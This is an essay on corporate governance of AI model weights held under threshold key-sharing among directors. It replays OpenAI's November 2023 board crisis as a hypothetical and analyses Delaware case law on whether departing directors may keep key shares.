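Suppose each of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023 had held one share of a key to the weights, with four shares needed to use it. No such key is known to have existed. The table assumes that each director would have used their share to support the side they took on Sam Altman's firing.

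| Rule | 17 November: four directors dismiss Altman | 20 November: Ilya Sutskever has changed sides | 29 November: a new board of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six keep their shares | The four can unlock | Two groups of three can each block, and neither can unlock | The new board has one share among its three members |
| Shares pass with seats | The four can unlock, but only if all of them agree | Sutskever can block alone | Three directors cannot reach a threshold of four |
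| Four old holders must approve new ones | The four can choose new keyholders | Neither side can | Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo can |

If all six directors had kept their shares, Altman and Brockman could not have blocked anything on the Friday, because blocking takes three shares. Sutskever's reversal would have given them the third, but D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley would also have had three, so the weights would have stayed locked until somebody else changed sides. The refreshing method could not have been relied on to break the deadlock, because Herzberg and colleagues assumed that fewer than half of the holders are hostile, and each side would have regarded exactly half as hostile.

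If departing directors had kept their shares, D'Angelo would have been the only share holder on the new board after the settlement, alongside Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. He could have unlocked the weights with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who were no longer directors. The five former directors who held shares could also have unlocked them without any current board member.

If shares had passed with board seats, they would have caused trouble sooner. Nobody took over Altman's and Brockman's seats, so only four shares would have been in use after the dismissal, and each of the four remaining directors would have had a veto. Even after Taylor and Summers received shares, the new board could not have reached the threshold. Unless somebody lowered the threshold, the weights would have stayed locked until four more directors joined on 8 March 2024.

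Lowering the threshold of a split key would have required four of the old shares, so people who had just lost their seats would have had to help. With a hardware device, an administrator might have been able to lower it alone. The administrators' boss was Mira Murati on Friday, Emmett Shear by Sunday night, and Altman again after the settlement. An administrator who followed the chain of command could have received contradictory instructions from three people within two weeks.

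Under the approval rule, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and D'Angelo could have chosen new keyholders after the settlement even if Toner and McCauley objected. Three of those four were executives whom the key was partly meant to restrain, including Altman, the chief executive.

But the approval rule gives an advantage to whoever acts first. On the Friday they dismissed Altman, the four directors could have reshared the key among themselves with a threshold of three. Once they had erased their old shares, Altman's and Brockman's would have been useless. After Sutskever's reversal, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still have unlocked the weights. Any later handover would have needed Toner's or McCauley's share, because Sutskever and D'Angelo would have held only two of the three shares required.

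Many of these problems come from giving shares to executives. If only the three outside directors had held shares, with a threshold of two, Sutskever's change of mind would not have affected the key. But when Toner and McCauley resigned, one of them would still have had to help D'Angelo transfer the key to the new holders. A company could make that help a condition of accepting a share, but a director leaving under pressure may not feel bound by it.

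### Restricting a newly elected board

A director who keeps her key share after leaving the board can obstruct her successors. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, but Delaware courts have considered similar arrangements in takeover battles, where directors who might soon lose their seats tried to limit what their successors could do.

In June 1997, the luxury home builder Toll Brothers adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive. If anyone acquired 15 per cent of the company's stock, all the other stockholders could buy more at half price, which would shrink the buyer's stake. Directors can normally cancel a pill, so a determined buyer can ask stockholders to elect new directors who will do so. Toll Brothers prevented this by providing that, until 2007, only the directors in office when the plan began, or successors they had approved, could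 cancel it.

In *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc* (FindLaw), the Court of Chancery found in 1998 that a stockholder had three sound legal arguments against the poison pill. First, only the charter can give some directors powers that others lack. Second, only stockholders can choose which directors have those powers. Third, a new board that could not cancel the pill would be unable to manage the company fully, as section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate statute entitles it to. The court was deciding whether the suit could go ahead, so it did not finally strike down the pill.

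The company had compared its old directors to a committee, to which a board may delegate nearly all its powers. The court replied that a board can abolish a committee at any time, whereas no new board could have ended this arrangement before 2007. The same distinction applies to key shares that directors keep after leaving. If the new board can cancel the shares, they are probably lawful but offer no protection against a captured board. If it cannot, they resemble the Toll Brothers plan and are arguably worse, because the people with the special power are no longer directors.

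A short time limit may not solve the problem. In August 1998 Mentor Graphics launched a hostile bid for Quickturn, which made equipment for testing chip designs, and tried to replace its board. Quickturn's directors responded with a rule that a newly elected majority could not cancel the company's poison pill for six months if doing so would help whoever had backed their election. They wanted new directors to have time to learn what the company was worth. Delaware's Supreme Court held the rule invalid under section 141(a), according to FindLaw's *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*. The rule limited the new board only on a sale of the company, but the court considered a sale fundamentally important to stockholders. Any such limit had to be in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained none.

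An AI company's weights may be its most valuable asset, so a court could well consider control of them fundamental too. The company could respond that its new board was still free to sell the business, change its strategy and run its models, and that the retained shares affected only exports. That argument becomes less convincing as more acts require the key. Making new directors wait for their shares would raise the same problem if the company needed those shares to reach the threshold.

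Quickturn's directors had more success with a bylaw amendment that delayed any special meeting requested by stockholders until 90 to 100 days after the company confirmed the request was valid. The Court of Chancery upheld the amendment, though it warned that such a delay would not always be reasonable, and Mentor did not appeal on this point. So a company may find it easier to defend a delay before a new board takes office than a restriction on that board afterwards. Keyholders who worry about a sudden takeover could ask for longer notice of elections and let the key shares pass with the board seats.

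### Obstructing the stockholders' vote

Courts also ask why a board adopted an obstacle. UIP, a real estate services company, had two stockholders with equal stakes. When one died, his widow, Marion Coster, received his stock. She and the other stockholder could not agree on new directors, so she asked a court to appoint a custodian. The company then issued stock, which diluted her stake and was intended to affect the voting (O'Connell, *UIP*, 2023).

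Delaware's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the transaction in June 2023. Youngwood, Waldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Reviewing Board Action Interfering With Director Elections or Stockholder Voting Rights* that the court accepted the lower court's findings that the directors had no inequitable purpose and had compelling justifications. Under the Supreme Court's test, the threat to the company must be "real and not pretextual" (quoted in CCH's *Corporate and commercial case law 2023 in review*), and the directors' motives must not be selfish or disloyal. Their response must also be reasonable, and must not pressure stockholders to vote a particular way or make their vote futile.

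Timing would therefore matter for key shares. If a board adopted a 30-day retention rule on its security staff's recommendation, when nobody was contesting control of the company, it could point to a real threat of theft. Adopting the same rule a week before an election it expected to lose would look like an attempt to stay in power, especially if the board had also reshared the key among its friends. Even the earlier rule could still be challenged in court. Toll Brothers was not facing any particular bid when it adopted its poison pill, and the court let the challenge proceed anyway.

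These rulings on voting would have had little bearing on OpenAI's nonprofit in 2023 because it had no stockholders. But Section 141 also applies to Delaware corporations without stock, unless their charters provide otherwise.

### Binding the board by contract

A company could instead promise in a contract that former directors will keep their key shares for a time. The law on such promises has changed since 2024.

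When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement that gave its founder, Ken Moelis, the right to approve most of the bank's important decisions. Nine years later, a pension fund that owned stock in the bank sued. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that parts of the agreement were unenforceable under section 141(a), as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) recounts. In an opinion three months later, the same court objected to a founder's right to approve major transactions in advance at another company, BRP. It said a similar clause might be valid in an ordinary commercial contract, but not in an agreement about how to govern the company.

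On that reasoning, a contract with a vault company that stores a share and follows the board's instructions would probably be safe, unlike a contract that let a former director overrule the board.

In the summer of 2024, Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) to the state's corporate statute. The section allows a company to promise its current or prospective stockholders that it will not do certain things without the consent of named people, who do not have to own stock. An AI company could therefore promise a stockholder that, for 30 days after a majority of the board changed, it would not export weights unless the former keyholders agreed. The section would not cover a contract with a departing director who owned no stock, such as Toner or McCauley at OpenAI.

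The company would owe the promise to the stockholder, who could presumably waive it, so it would be a poor defence against a controlling stockholder who wants the export. It would work better if the company made the promise to an investor with a different interest, such as a charity. The directors would still have to meet their fiduciary duties when they signed it.

The Moelis case ended in January 2026, when Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. The court applied a three-year limit by analogy, counting from 2014, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It did not decide whether the agreement was valid, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that it also avoided substantive discussion of the amendment to section 122. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding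 Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that the terms of such agreements will become harder to challenge in practice.

This could matter a lot for a rule that may go unused for years. If a company signed an agreement on retained key shares in 2026 and its board was replaced in 2031, a stockholder might be too late to argue that the agreement was invalid from the start. She could probably still object to how the former directors were using their key shares.

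### Putting the rule in the charter

A charter provision would remove the most serious objection. Quickturn lost because its charter did not limit the board's authority, and the Toll Brothers court also relied on the absence of a charter provision. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* explains that because the company could lawfully have achieved the same thing by amending its charter, the court treated the Moelis agreement as voidable, meaning that it stood unless someone challenged it in time.

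A director who leaves the board gives up most of the duties that came with her seat, so if she kept her key share under a contract, she might be free to use it however she liked within the contract's terms. The charter would also solve this problem. Anyone who receives board powers through a charter takes on the board's duties with them, so a former director who kept her share under the charter would have to use it carefully and loyally.

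Stockholders would have to approve the provision unless it was in the original charter. Even if they approved it, a court could examine why the directors had proposed it. As with other charter rules, a controlling stockholder with a friendly new board could repeal it, unless repeal required a larger majority or the consent of someone outside the dispute.

Letting former directors keep their shares is easier to defend legally if they must sign for any export that the new board has validly approved, because the shares then hardly limit the new board's authority. A former director could delay an impostor, or a board whose election was in dispute, but she could not overrule a legitimate board over a policy disagreement.

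### How much delay is worth having

Retained shares matter mostly when many directors leave together, as when somebody replaces a majority of the board. In a 4-of-7 scheme, departing directors can block a decision on their own only if at least four leave within the retention period, so the rule causes little difficulty when one director retires.

The device cannot distinguish an honest replacement of directors from a capture of the board. Stockholders might remove four directors for ignoring a theft or taking bribes. Those four could then obstruct the new board for a month and use that power to bargain for money or immunity from a lawsuit. Meanwhile, the company might need the key to restore a damaged model. Transferring key shares along with board seats would avoid this, but it would also let a captured board copy the weights to somebody else's servers on its first day.

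For exports, the delay is usually justified, because no court can retrieve weights that a captured board has already sent abroad. A legitimate board that waits 30 days to open a new data centre loses some time and money, but a court can shorten the wait by ordering the former directors to sign. Thirty days should be long enough for a judge to hear both sides and forbid the export until there is a ruling, though not long enough to settle a dispute over who controls the company. Quickturn's case was urgent, and it still took more than four months from the first complaint to the Supreme Court's decision.

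The argument is much weaker for restoring a back-up on the company's own servers, where delay could do serious damage and the weights do not leave the company. A company could use separate keys for restoration and export. Shares of the restoration key would pass with the board seats immediately, while shares of the export key would stay with the departing directors for 30 days. The threshold for restoration would be a fraction of the directors in office, so that a board of three could still meet it.
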